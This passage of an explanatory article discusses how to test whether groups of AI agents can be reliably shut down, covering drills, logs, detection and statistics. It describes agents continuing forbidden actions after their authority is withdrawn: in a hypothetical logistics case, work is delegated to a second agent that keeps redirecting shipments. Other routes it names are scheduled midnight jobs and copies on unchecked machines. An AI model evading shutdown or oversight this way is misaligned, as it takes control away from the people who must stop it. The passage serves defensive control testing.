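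The test also has to cover agents working together, because one may have passed work to another. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. Testing the agents one at a time could miss this, since each might stop correctly when it had no other agent to delegate to.

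A system passes the shutdown test only if every agent, delegated process and queued job stops before it can do unacceptable harm. An average stopping time can hide a failure. If 99 agents stop in one second and the last takes ten minutes, the average is about seven seconds. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so the last agent could do similar damage long before it stopped. Examiners also need to keep watching long enough for scheduled work to start. If they leave after half an hour, they could miss a job that an agent has set to run at midnight.

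The evidence should come from logs that the agents cannot alter, including logs from the systems they were using. If the logs are missing, Eurasia Review recommends treating control as unverified and reducing the agents' permissions. A new model, tool, permission or pattern of delegation calls for another drill.

Passing a drill would prove that a particular group of agents stopped, under the tested conditions, within a measured time. Repeating the drill strengthens the result only slowly. After 20 successful drills and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 drills without a failure, all under conditions similar to real use.

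Passing a shutdown test is little evidence of how quickly people would notice that they needed to order a shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, but agents had already acted on the live internet. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. Organisations could test detection separately by having an agent make a harmless but forbidden request without telling the monitoring staff when.

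A drill also can't rule out a copy of an agent on a computer nobody thought to check. A short drill doesn't show whether the organisation can manage without its agents. If a hospital stops its agents for ten minutes at night, it learns that the stop order works. To find out whether its managers could realistically give that order on a busy Monday, it would have to keep the agents off for a whole shift while the staff did the work themselves.
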